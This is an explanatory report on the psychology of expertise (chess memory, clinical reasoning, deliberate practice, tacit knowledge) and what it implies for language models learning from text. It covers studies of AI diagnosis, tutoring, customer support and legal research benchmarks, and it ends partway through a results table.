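The psychology of expertise supports two opposite predictions about language models. Experts seem to rely on a large store of remembered patterns, and a model that has read millions of cases could have a bigger store than any person, in many fields at once. But people usually build their store by making decisions and finding out whether they were right. If that is the only way to build one, reading should not be enough. The results of a 2025 Microsoft study of difficult diagnoses fit the first prediction much better, although the study used the kind of case that favours a system that learned by reading.

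### Chess positions and chunks

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied what makes chess masters better than weaker players. Chase and Simon (1973) recount in *Perception in Chess* that he found masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, or perhaps fewer, but better ones. Masters could also look at a position for five seconds and then put nearly all the pieces back from memory.

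Chase and Simon repeated the memory test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and rebuilt it on an empty board. On middle-game positions from real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the researchers shuffled the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. So the master had a better memory only for arrangements that occur in chess.

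Chase and Simon proposed that players remember chunks, groups of pieces that they recognize as a unit. If short-term memory has room for about five chunks, a master who recalls 20 pieces must be fitting four or five into each. The researchers timed the players as they put down the pieces and treated a pause of two seconds or more as the start of a new chunk. Remembering whole games didn't seem to help. In a follow-up test, the master recognized four of nine positions and recalled them only slightly better than the others (83% against 79%).

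A master knows about 50,000 such patterns, by the usual estimate. Three players is a tiny sample, but the theory has held up well. *Expert Memory* compares four theories of chess memory and finds that chunking fits most of the data, though a later version called template theory fits best. One detail needed correcting, because a 1996 analysis of many studies found that experts keep a slight advantage even on random boards, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo*. That finding supports the theory, because random boards will contain a few familiar groups of pieces by chance.

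Knowledge can be very specific to a field and still be available to a reader. A chess skill that stops working when someone shuffles the pieces is extremely specialized, which seems to favour the specialized-expertise view, but Chase and Simon took their positions from chess books and magazines, where anyone can study them.

### Doctors and their cases

In the 1970s, Arthur Elstein's group at Michigan State University looked for a general skill of clinical reasoning by watching experienced doctors and students examine standardized patients while thinking aloud. The group published its results as a book in 1978. Norman (2005), in *Research in clinical reasoning*, describes the findings of this group and a similar one at McMaster University. Within a few minutes, nearly everyone had formed some hypotheses and begun collecting information to test them. Students did this as well as experts did,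 but the experts' hypotheses were better.

Elstein also found that a doctor's success on one problem barely predicted success on the next, with correlations typically between .1 and .3. This result is known as case specificity. In a later experiment, reported in *Do different response formats affect how test takers approach a clinical reasoning task?*, the average correlation across six cases was .09. Elstein and Schwarz (2002) reviewed the research in *Evidence base of clinical diagnosis* and concluded that accuracy depends less on a doctor's strategy than on mastery of the content.

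Case specificity is weaker evidence against a general diagnostic ability than it seems, because success on any single case is partly luck. If doctors' scores on any two cases correlate at .2, then by the standard formula for lengthening a test, their totals on 20 cases should correlate with their totals on another 20 at (20 × .2) ÷ (1 + 19 × .2), or .83. A hospital that watched its doctors for long enough could identify the better diagnosticians and still have little idea which doctors would solve the next case. The better diagnosticians might share broad knowledge rather than a way of reasoning.

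AI benchmarks also add up scores on hundreds of questions, so models' medical and legal totals can be almost perfectly correlated even if success with one patient barely predicts success with the next.

Henk Schmidt and Henny Boshuizen proposed a theory of how doctors organize their medical knowledge. *How expertise develops in medicine* (Schmidt and Rikers, 2007) illustrates it with a young drug user who has a high fever, shaking chills and needle marks. A sixth-year medical student explains the symptoms one by one, in terms of bacteria, antibodies, toxins and widening arteries. An experienced internist says that the patient has sepsis from a dirty needle. With experience, a single concept has come to stand for the whole explanation, which the theory calls encapsulation. A doctor who has recognized sepsis no longer needs every symptom. This would explain why the chess memory test mostly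 fails to pick out experts in medicine, where students part-way through training often remember more details of a case than experts do.

As doctors see more patients, they reorganize this knowledge again into illness scripts, which include who tends to get a disease and in what circumstances. A fever in the middle of a flu epidemic suggests flu, unless the patient has just come back from a region with malaria. In an experiment, Hobus gave doctors 16 short cases, each with one complaint and some facts about the patient's circumstances, and the experienced doctors were almost twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones. When he took the circumstances out, the difference disappeared.

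If one small experiment can be trusted, the experienced doctors' entire advantage came from knowing which kinds of patients tend to get which diseases. Schmidt and Rikers think doctors learn this mainly from practice and only a little from teaching. But a reader may be able to learn it too, since textbooks link malaria to travel, and case reports routinely give a patient's age, job and recent trips.

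Published cases overrepresent unusual patients, since journal editors prefer them to routine cases such as flu. A system that learned only from journals might expect rare diseases too often. According to Elstein and Schwarz, doctors make a similar mistake because unusual cases are easier to remember.

### Practice with feedback

In 1993, K. Anders Ericsson and two colleagues argued that expert performance largely reflects how much deliberate practice a person has done. They had asked violinists at a music academy to estimate how many hours they had practised. By the age of 20, the best had averaged more than 10,000 hours, the good ones about 7,800 and the least accomplished about 4,600. In *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, Ericsson and Harwell (2019) restate the original definition of deliberate practice, in which a qualified teacher picks a goal and an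 exercise for one student, who tries it, gets immediate feedback and tries again.

Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, tested the claim by pooling 88 studies. Deliberate practice explained 26% of the variation in performance in games, 21% in music and 18% in sports, but 4% in education and less than 1% in the professions. Even in chess, where practice matters most, some players in a study they cite had reached master level after about 3,000 hours, while others had taken more than 23,000.

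The figure for professions comes from only seven results and 321 people. The average correlation was .05, with a p-value of .62, which implies a margin of error of about .20 either way. The true correlation could plausibly be as high as .25, but even that would account for only about 6% of the variation, far below the figure for games.

One possible reason is that professional work is less predictable. Across all the studies, practice explained 24% of the variation in highly predictable activities, such as running, and 4% in unpredictable ones, such as handling an emergency in an aircraft. Ericsson and Harwell argue instead that Macnamara and colleagues counted many activities that weren't deliberate practice, such as simply doing one's job, which they call naïve practice. When Ericsson and Harwell kept only the results that met their criteria, practice explained 29% of the variation, or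 61% after a correction for measurement error.

Both explanations could be right. A lawyer doesn't get to repeat yesterday's hearing with a teacher correcting her, so professionals may do very little practice of the kind Ericsson studied. That would help explain why years of experience predict job performance so poorly. It would also make the theory hard to test in the professions, because there would be so little of this practice to measure.

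### When to trust a hunch

Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement, and Gary Klein had studied firefighters whose snap decisions were often good. In a joint 2009 paper, the two psychologists agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough for cues to predict what will happen, and the expert needs long practice in it with prompt, clear feedback. The expert's own confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is right.

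Paul Meehl had raised a more basic doubt in 1954. He reviewed studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas and found that the formulas usually did at least as well. One reason is that a formula weighs the same facts the same way every time. Elstein and Schwarz describe doctors who give extra weight to whatever they heard last or stay too close to their first estimate.

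Doctors may also neglect how common a disease is. Suppose 2% of patients with a complaint have a disease, and a positive test is ten times as likely in people who have it as in people who don't. Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds of 2 to 98 by ten after a positive test, which gives 20 to 98, or a probability of about 17%. A doctor struck by how well the patient fits the textbook description might guess much higher.

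Meehl allowed for exceptions. A formula might predict that a man will go to the cinema this week because he goes every week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it.

These ideas imply different approaches to different professional judgements. Diagnosis meets the first condition fairly well, because diseases produce symptoms through stable biology. Feedback is less reliable. An anaesthetist sees the effect of a decision within seconds, but a family doctor whose patient doesn't come back may never find out whether the patient recovered or went to another doctor. Intuition should therefore be better in some specialties than in others, and a formula should help most where the relevant facts are few and easy to measure.

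Forecasting the outcome of a lawsuit is harder. Courts follow precedent, so the hypothetical sales manager's lawyer can use some regular cues, such as the length of the ban and the area it covers. A simple formula using those cues might predict Delaware rulings about as well as she does. But many disputes settle, so she never learns how the judge would have ruled, and the others can take years. Her advantage over the formula would come from unusual facts it leaves out, like the broken leg or, in this case, the manager's deferred bonus.

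Someone who picks stocks gets feedback every day but has few reliable cues to learn from. If a visible pattern predicted price rises, other investors would buy on it until it stopped working. Over a few months, luck can easily outweigh skill, so a stock picker may learn mostly false lessons from prompt feedback. A formula won't forecast prices well either, though a rule such as buying the whole market is at least cheap and consistent.

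### What this means for a reader of text

If expertise is a large store of patterns, a language model should do well wherever the cues are regular and people have published many cases. It should also do well in many fields at once, which no human expert can, because a doctor who spends 20 years learning about kidneys doesn't have time to learn as much about skin. Text would not help much with picking stocks, since there are few lasting patterns to learn.

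The opposite prediction is that patterns become usable only when someone acts on them and sees the result, so a student can't learn to use them just by reading about a thousand patients without treating any. The philosopher Michael Polanyi and the sociologist Harry Collins made related arguments about knowledge that people can't put into words.

Reading is closer to practice for a language model than for a student, because training includes a kind of feedback. In pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and the training process adjusts it based on the actual text. Predicting the biopsy result at the end of a case report is a little like making a diagnosis and then checking it. But if a legal memo ends with the lawyer's opinion and the dispute later settled, the model can learn only what lawyers tend to think. Reading should therefore be most useful where the text records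 outcomes as well as opinions.

A finished case report doesn't provide practice in choosing what to do. It contains the tests somebody thought to order, usually without the ones that would have wasted time. A model that learned from such reports might recognize a disease from a full description and still be bad at deciding what to ask a new patient.

### A test on 304 difficult cases

Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft tested that ability in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), using 304 consecutive teaching cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025. The doctor or model started with two or three sentences about the case, then had to ask questions, order specific tests, and commit to one diagnosis. Ordinary medical benchmarks give the whole description at the start.

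A second language model, the gatekeeper, had the full case file and revealed only what was asked for. If someone ordered a test that the published case didn't mention, the gatekeeper made up a plausible result, because "not available" would have hinted that the test wasn't useful for the diagnosis. Physicians checked 508 of its replies and found eight possibly inappropriate, but none that revealed the diagnosis. A third model, OpenAI's o3, scored each diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as correct. Because o3 was also one of the models being tested, the researchers had physicians score a sample, and the physicians mostly agreed with o3's scores.

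The researchers also built the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a harness in which one model plays five doctors with different jobs. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, another picks the tests that would best distinguish between them, and the other three challenge the leading diagnosis, object to wasteful tests and check for mistakes. The costs below are estimates based on US prices.

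| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians (56 newest cases only) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, low-cost setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Memorized answers probably don't explain the models' scores. Most of the 56 newest cases came out after the models' training data ended, and the AI systems tended to do slightly better on those. On the same 56 cases, MAI-DxO with o3 scored 83.9% and the best physician scored 41%.

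This result fits the pattern-store prediction well. It also gives some support to the practice prediction, because o3 spent more than two and a half times as much per case as the physicians did. In the researchers' view, o3 on its own tended to order tests that seemed reasonable rather than those that would narrow down the diagnosis at the lowest cost. One patient, hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 investigated antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan, spent $3,431 and got the wrong answer. With MAI-DxO, the model asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and got the right answer for $795.

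But the fix for this weakness was a set of written instructions. MAI-DxO makes the model list its hypotheses and choose tests to separate them, without retraining it or giving it experience with patients. This is roughly the method that Elstein saw both students and experts use. For o3, MAI-DxO cut costs by 40% in the no-budget setting and added 3.3 points of accuracy, which wasn't statistically significant. Weaker models gained more. At least in this test, much of what o3 lacked was a procedure that somebody could write down.

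Developers of reasoning models such as o3 also use reinforcement learning, possibly on medical tasks, so the study can't show what reading alone would achieve.

### Breadth, depth and the physicians' 20%

The 21 physicians, 17 primary care doctors and four hospital generalists, had a median of 12 years' experience. They worked alone and took about 12 minutes per case. The researchers barred them from using search engines, textbooks, medical databases or AI because they could have found the published cases online. But a primary care doctor with a patient like these would normally look things up and then refer the patient to a specialist. The 19.9% therefore measures what generalists can diagnose from memory, and is a poor estimate of how often patients like these get a correct diagnosis.

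Nori and colleagues explain the gap by saying that frontier models combine a generalist's range with a specialist's depth. The study supports the claim about range, because the cases came from all over medicine and no single doctor could know them all. But no specialists took part, so the study can't establish that the models have a specialist's depth. A kidney specialist working on the kidney cases might have matched or beaten o3. The researchers also ask whether a model should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team.

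Kahneman and Klein's conditions also suggest that these cases were poorly suited to human intuition. The journal picks cases because they are difficult and instructive, and many involve diseases that a family doctor might see once in a career or never. Such a doctor has had no chance to practise on them and get feedback, but a model may have read dozens of reports about the same disease. The experienced doctors in Hobus's experiment had their advantage in general practice, where they see the same common illnesses repeatedly.

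None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the study couldn't measure how often the models would wrongly diagnose a serious disease in someone who just had a cold. Such errors matter in a clinic, where needless tests cost money and can do harm. Nori and colleagues say they don't know whether the gains would carry over to everyday conditions.

The gatekeeper also did some of the expert's work. Anyone who asked about a rash or ordered a scan got a description in clinical language, which a doctor had written for the journal or the gatekeeper had made up. In a real clinic, somebody has to look at the skin or the image and interpret it. Neither the physicians nor the models had to use this skill, which is the medical skill most like a chess master's five-second look at a board.

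## Can a model learn tacit and procedural skill?

A language model can learn a skill that nobody has written down if the skill leaves traces in its training data. The most direct evidence comes from maths tutoring and customer support, where chat logs capture almost everything that matters. Even there, workers' speed and tone improve more clearly than their success at solving the problem. A model has less to learn from in physical examinations and court hearings, because much less of what happens is recorded.

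### Knowing how, and being able to say how

In the 1940s the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued against the idea that acting intelligently means consulting a rule and then applying it. A person can consult a rule well or badly. If doing it well required consulting a second rule, that would require a third, and nobody would ever get started. A strong chess player could teach a weak one every maxim he knows, and the weak player might still not see which maxim fits the position. Similarly, the lawyer's checklist can remind her to check for new decisions, but she has to judge when she has checked enough.

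Some philosophers reject Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing facts. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows a fact, namely that a certain way of moving is a way to ride. Even if they are right, someone who has only read a description of that way of moving still won't be able to ride.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." Most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd without being able to explain how. Polanyi noted that the police had found a partial way around this. They showed a witness a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features, and the witness chose the ones that matched. The witness could convey the face this way, but still couldn't explain how he recognized a match.

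### The laser that nobody could build from the instructions

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new gas laser from Canada. No team got one working from published instructions alone, or with help only from a go-between who hadn't built one. The teams that succeeded had all dealt with somebody who had a working laser, and some teams failed even with that help.

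One missing detail was that the wire from a capacitor to an electrode had to be short. Some scientists had got this right by copying the layout of a working laser, but they didn't know that the length mattered, so they couldn't have put it in an article. Once somebody understood the problem, they could explain it to others in a single sentence.

Collins later sorted tacit knowledge by why it is tacit. Some is unsaid, like the length of the wire, because people keep it secret, think it too obvious to mention, or haven't noticed it. Some is bodily, like balancing on a bicycle. The rest is collective: it belongs to a community's practice and changes with it. Cycling through city traffic takes more than balance, since a cyclist has to know what local drivers expect and when a driver's glance means "go ahead". Collins thinks machines could in principle match bodily skill, but he considers collective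 knowledge the real obstacle because nobody knows how to make a machine a member of a society.

Researchers often use "tacit" for knowledge that people could state but haven't. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025), a model interviewed simulated employees, also played by language models, about the columns of a data table. It recovered the full description in 94.9% of cases, but the employees could state what they knew as soon as it asked.

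### Talking like an expert

Collins also spent years among physicists who search for gravitational waves, without doing any of the physics himself. In a 2006 test, he and a physicist answered the same questions about the field, and nine researchers tried to work out who was who. Seven couldn't tell, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist. He and Robert Evans call this interactional expertise, which is fluency in the language of a speciality gained by talking with the people who practise it, without practising it oneself.

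That sounds a lot like a language model, which can discuss surgery without having performed it. But Collins learned by talking to physicists, who corrected him and told him things they would never have printed. He and Evans rank knowledge that comes only from reading the literature lower, because a reader can't tell which papers specialists have stopped taking seriously. Collins's example is a late paper by Joseph Weber, a pioneer of the field, which looked like ordinary published science but was ignored by other physicists. A model trained only on journals might give it full weight. Models also train on forums and other informal writing, so they probably fall somewhere between someone who only reads the literature and someone who regularly talks with specialists.

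The idea applies less well to models when the work itself is done in words. Collins could discuss a gravitational-wave detector but couldn't build one, whereas writing a legal memo is itself legal work. If a model is fluent enough to write memos that practising lawyers can't fault, it makes little sense to say that it can only talk about law. Surgery is different because describing an operation, however fluently, is not the same as performing it.

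### How unstated skill could reach a model

Experts make choices in their writing that they never explain. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, give the example of an email refusing an employee a raise. A model has seen many similar messages, so it will probably write this one in a professional and conciliatory tone, even though no programmer has defined either word. It could also learn from examples how good lawyers order their arguments. But finished documents leave out abandoned drafts and anything the writer took for granted. A model that had read every article about the new laser would have known no more about the wire than the teams that failed.

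Reinforcement learning can pass on skill that the teacher can't describe. A senior lawyer may know which of two memos is better without being able to say why, and developers can train a model on thousands of such rankings. She would convey her standards by choosing, as Polanyi's witness did. If the model is instead graded against written criteria, like those that AI companies hire professionals to write, the grades convey only what the professionals managed to state. Reinforcement learning also works best when attempts are easy to repeat and results arrive quickly. A coding model can run its program thousands of times, but nobody can repeat a trial that often to find the best opening statement.

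A model can also learn from records that pair what an expert faced with what she did and, ideally, what happened next. X-rays filed with radiologists' readings are one example. Such records could have solved the laser problem too, if somebody had measured the wires in lasers that worked and lasers that didn't. But a model may match the experts' decisions for a bad reason. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes an image model that appeared to recognize horses but was relying on a watermark on the horse pictures in its data.

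### A different sense of "tacit"

Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. Under his definition, a system tacitly knows a rule if a single internal mechanism produces all the answers the rule covers and the system contains no written statement of the rule. A network that had memorized separate replies to "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" and "Which city do I visit to see the Eiffel Tower?" would answer "Paris" both times without having this kind of knowledge.

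Davies set three conditions for a system to have tacit knowledge. Its inputs and outputs must mean something, inputs with related meanings must go through a common mechanism, and those inputs must share a feature that triggers the mechanism. He thought neural networks would fail the last condition because they represent the same word a little differently in each context. Budding relaxes this condition, arguing that a model need only represent similar inputs by similar sets of numbers.

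Budding's main evidence is an experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited facts inside GPT-J, an early language model. If one mechanism handles each fact, then an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, should also change the answers to rephrased questions about the tower without changing answers about other landmarks. The edits mostly behaved this way. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Other researchers found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the experiment may not have located the mechanism.

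Anyone can say where the Eiffel Tower is, so this isn't tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, which concerns what a person can't express. Davies was concerned with how a system stores what it knows. Even if Budding is entirely right, it doesn't follow that a model can learn how to calm an angry client. Her approach is more useful for the problem of the watermarked horses, since editing a model can help show whether it relies on a general mechanism or on memorized cases.

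### Can a model explain tutors better than they explain themselves?

In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried to extract skill from a record of decisions. They used 700 maths tutoring chats with children in first to fifth grade. Each chat ends with a child's mistake, followed by a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. Other researchers had already interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step guide: identify the type of error, pick a strategy, and identify the intention behind the strategy. Cho's team gave GPT-4o 320 of the chats and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. The version of that process they later showed to novices had eight steps.

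To test the guides, the researchers had GPT-4o use each one to respond to mistakes in 122 other chats. They then gave the guides to people who had never tutored maths, and analysed the replies of 456 participants. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10 on usefulness and caring, and also scored its own replies on how human they sounded.

| Guide | Model's replies, gain over no guide | Novices' replies, points behind the experts |
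|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Experts' own account | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Written by GPT-4o without the chats | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Written by GPT-4o from the chats, limited to three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Written by GPT-4o from the chats, any number of steps | 0.72 | −0.09 |

Novices with the best guide scored about as well as the experts, and significantly better than novices who had the experts' own account. Most of that advantage came from sounding more caring, where they scored 0.82 points higher. The difference in usefulness was not significant. The first step in GPT-4o's guide was to acknowledge the child's effort, and about 60% of replies began with something like "Good try". The experts' account also included encouragement, but only as one of many strategies.

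The format may explain part of the result. When GPT-4o had to fit its guide into three steps, the guide no longer did significantly better than the experts' account, so novices may have found eight concrete instructions easier to follow than a menu. General teaching tips from two American colleges also worked about as well overall as the guide drawn from the chats when GPT-4o used them to write replies. However, that guide scored 0.40 and 0.60 points higher on usefulness than the two sets of tips, which is the study's best sign that the model had learned something specific to maths tutoring.

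The grader, GPT-4o, is another weakness. It scored the experts' replies only about 0.04 points higher than those GPT-4o wrote without a guide, so either the plain model was already as good as an expert or the grader missed much of what makes experts good. As a check, eight experienced tutors marked 40 of the replies. Their rankings agreed well with the grader's on caring (correlation 0.79) but less well on usefulness (0.54).

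The paper's title also claims more than the experiment could show. The researchers measured whether the guide led to better replies, but advice can improve replies without accurately describing how experts think. The guide also contains no knowledge that is impossible to put into words. "Acknowledge the student's effort" is at most something the experts had left unsaid, and any teacher could have supplied it. Still, finding useful advice that experts left out of their own account is valuable, especially to an organization whose best people are about to retire.

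The ability seems to depend on general capability. Two Claude models from 2025 mostly reproduced the main findings, but with Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model from 2024, the extracted guides worked no better than no guide. This arguably supports the general-capability view, since the better general models were also better at picking up a specialist's habits.

### The customer-support study

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had earlier studied 5,172 agents who answered small businesses' technical questions by chat for a large software company. The company gave some of them an assistant that suggested replies, with most of them getting it in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant's developer had trained a GPT model on past chats labelled by outcome, and had flagged the ones handled by top performers.

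Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before and did slightly worse on quality. Assisted agents with two months' experience performed as well as unassisted agents with more than six.

The model may have learned what the best agents do and passed it on to the others. For instance, the best agents often ask more questions before diagnosing the problem, which is slower at first but saves them from fixing the wrong one. In an early abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggested that the model spreads the "potentially tacit knowledge of more able workers". In a later abstract, they wrote "best practices" instead, which is easier to defend.

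Several other explanations fit these gains. The assistant also gave agents links to the company's technical documents, which only retrieves domain knowledge and would help novices most. The gains were largest on fairly rare problems, where a novice is likely to lack information. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and served American customers, and the assistant made their English more fluent. Agents may also have copied good suggestions without learning from them. The researchers have some evidence against this, because when the software failed, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before they got it.

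To isolate what the top performers contributed, the company would have had to give some agents a version trained without the top performers' chats. A newer experiment comes fairly close. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,940 new agents at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. About half, chosen at random, got an assistant for four weeks in early 2024. Alibaba had trained it on service chats, order details and customer information, with no mention in the training description of extra weight for the best agents. The weakest agents again gained the most, so that pattern alone is poor evidence that a model has captured what top performers know.

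The Alibaba assistant also improved the conversation more than the outcome. Agents with access to it identified the customer's issue 8% faster and got slightly higher ratings, but customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted how these agents handled several chats at once. Blind trust in it is an unlikely cause, because they used it less than other agents did.

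Tone may be the easiest part of these jobs to learn from chats, because it is fully visible in the text. The chat usually ends before it is clear whether a child understood the fraction or a refund arrived.

### Skill that leaves little trace

A doctor who presses on a painful abdomen can feel whether the muscles tighten. If they do, she writes "guarding" in her notes. A model trained on those notes can learn what guarding implies, which may be most of the diagnosis, but neither a model nor a student can learn from the word what guarding feels like.

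Polanyi described a medical student who looks at chest X-rays beside an experienced radiologist. At first the student sees only the heart and ribs, and the radiologist seems to be describing things that aren't there. After some weeks of looking and listening, the student begins to see them too. Developers can train a model in a similar way, because hospitals keep both the images and the reports. Hospitals don't routinely record how an abdomen felt to the doctor examining it. If they did, perhaps with pressure sensors in a glove, a model might learn to examine by touch too, and on Collins's account nothing about bodily knowledge rules that out.

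Reading a client raises a different problem. Suppose the software company's executive insists he wants to sue the departing sales manager, but hesitates when the lawyer mentions the cost. A transcript probably won't show the hesitation. A model that can process sound might learn what it means from an audio recording, but lawyers' conversations with clients are confidential, so developers will get few recordings.

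A model may lose less by failing to learn courtroom instinct. A trial lawyer who changes her tone because a juror has folded his arms rarely finds out what the juror was thinking. One of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an expert's intuition is that she has had enough feedback to learn whether her hunches are right, and this lawyer has had little. Some of what passes for reading a courtroom may be confidence without skill, which a model doesn't need to learn.

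Shifting norms are harder to dismiss. How long a lawyer can take to answer opposing counsel, or how low an opening offer can go before it becomes an insult, depends on what other local lawyers do. A lawyer who misjudges these norms gets an unfriendly phone call and adjusts. A model can look up a new court rule, but not a change in manners that nobody has written about. Collins would say that only a member of the community can keep up. His own success with the physicists is some evidence against this, since he needed their company and conversation but never had to do the physics. A model might get something similar from reading a law firm's correspondence every day, if the firm and its clients agreed and the developer kept updating the model.

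Heavy use of models could also degrade the records they learn from. In the customer-support study, the top agents followed more of the assistant's suggestions over time, even though the suggestions made their chats slightly worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that future versions would have fewer original answers to learn from and might be worse at solving new problems.

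## Can domain knowledge be supplied when the question is asked?

Much domain knowledge can be supplied when the question is asked, at least in law. General models answer far more legal research questions correctly when they can search than when they work from memory. But the best models still fail nearly half the questions on a strict test, and better access to legal sources seems to fix only some of these failures.

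### One question, from index to answer

A trucking company in Virginia chose two refrigerated trailers from a manufacturer. A finance company bought them and leased them to the trucking company. Four months later the compressors failed, and the manufacturer then went bankrupt and stopped honouring its warranty. Under the lease, payments are due whatever happens. Can the trucking company stop paying, and is the finance company responsible for the trailers?

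Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Research Bench*, describe the Vals AI test that this question comes from. Practising US lawyers wrote its 413 questions. A model with retrieval would answer this one in roughly five steps:

1. Long before anyone asks the question, software collects statutes, court opinions and other pages and builds an index of them. A simple index lists the pages on which each word appears. Many indexes also store a list of numbers for each passage, calculated so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
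2. The model writes a search query, and the search engine returns links with short excerpts. The question never uses the term "finance lease", the legal name for this three-way arrangement, so the model has to think of it. A search for "broken trailer stop paying" might bring up advice for people who bought a bad car.
3. The model chooses which results to open. In Vals AI's harness it can also store a long document and later ask for the relevant passages, so a court opinion doesn't have to fit in its input.
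4. The software adds the chosen passages to the input, next to the question. One is section 8.2A-407 of the Virginia Code, which makes a business's promises under a finance lease "irrevocable and independent" once it has accepted the goods.
5. The model writes an answer and cites a source for each legal point.

According to an answer reproduced on Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), the test's public leaderboard, the truckers should keep paying and file a claim against the bankrupt manufacturer. Most of the answer's eight sources are sections of the Virginia Code. The only court decision is from Iowa, and the official commentary comes from a Kansas government website. Both concern the uniform text that Virginia also adopted, so a lawyer might well cite them, but neither binds a Virginia court.

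Writing a query to find the relevant law already takes some legal knowledge. A model that has never encountered finance leases won't look up the rules on them. The lawyers in the legal research study by Vals AI (2025) used this kind of knowledge when they recognized "sponsor" and "broker" as securities terms.

In practice, a model searches and reads many times. Claude Opus 4.8 made 38 tool calls on the trailer question and cited eight authorities, all of which checked out, but it failed because it missed one of the 12 points the lawyers required. Kimi K2.6 made 174 calls and covered every point, but it cited nothing and also failed.

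### Tuning the model or filling its input

Domain tuning stores the knowledge in the model itself. That could help with the trailer question, because a tuned model may be quicker to recognize a finance lease. But tuning is a poor way to keep up with changes in the law. After the Delaware Supreme Court's non-compete ruling in February 2026, a legal publisher only had to add the decision to its index, while a company that relied on tuning would have had to train its model again. A tuned model also can't reliably show where a statement came from, because training blends all the documents into one set of numbers.

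A company can do both. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, built its own model, Thomson, on open-source foundations. It compared Thomson searching Westlaw with frontier models searching the web, and Thomson did better. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Says Its Homegrown AI Model Now Rivals the Frontier Labs* (2026) points out that this mainly tests the sources. Any good model should do better with Westlaw than with the open web, and the comparison doesn't show how the frontier models would have done with Westlaw. The *MedMeta* comparison in medicine was fairer because the tuned and untuned models got the same documents. Tuning made no significant difference in that comparison.

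Tuning may still make sense as a way to save money. On Vals AI's leaderboard, GLM Legal, presumably tuned for law, got 41.8% of questions fully right at a cost of 5 cents each. The general model GLM 5.3 got 49.0% right at $2.24 each. Vals AI doesn't say which model GLM Legal was built from, so the figures can't show what the tuning contributed.

Another option is to put whole documents in the model's input and skip the search. This avoids the risk of selecting the wrong passages, and it suits jobs where someone already knows which documents matter. Legora, for example, had GPT-6 Astra check a set of draft accounts against their supporting records, 41 documents in all. According to Artificial Lawyer, it found all four errors that Legora had planted, including a gap of £500,000. (Legora doesn't say whether all 41 documents were in the input at once.)

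Legal research usually starts without a known set of documents. OpenAI's legal index covers more than 230 million web pages. Even at 500 tokens a page, that would be 115 billion tokens, far more than any model can take as input, so the relevant pages have to be selected first.

### Astra for Law

OpenAI launched Astra for Law on September 17, 2026. *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) describes it as GPT-6 Astra combined with settings, tools and context for professional legal work. The product is a useful case because the same general model took the same test with and without the legal additions.

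In OpenAI's comparison on 200 questions from Vals AI's test, GPT-6 Astra with web search got 38.7% fully right and Astra for Law got 54%, Business Standard reports. OpenAI also says Astra for Law found 24% more of the reference cases on case-law questions, and up to 54% more of the relevant passages on a set OpenAI had audited. With 200 questions, chance could plausibly account for up to 10 points of the 15-point difference, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

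The index, which covers US cases, statutes, regulations, court rules and administrative decisions, may not account for the whole improvement. Mint's *OpenAI launches Astra for Law in US* notes that OpenAI also gave the model instructions for legal analysis and writing. The system is set up to distinguish a court's holding, the part of a decision that binds later courts, from its other remarks, and to deal with cases that weaken an argument. This is procedural knowledge that somebody has written down. To separate the effects of the index and the instructions, OpenAI would have to test each without the other.

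Mint also stresses that these results come from OpenAI's own evaluation. Vals AI has since run both systems itself, though not on the same version of the model.

| System | Who ran the test | Questions | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, web search | OpenAI | 200 validation | 38.7% |
| Astra for Law, September | OpenAI | 200 validation | 54% |
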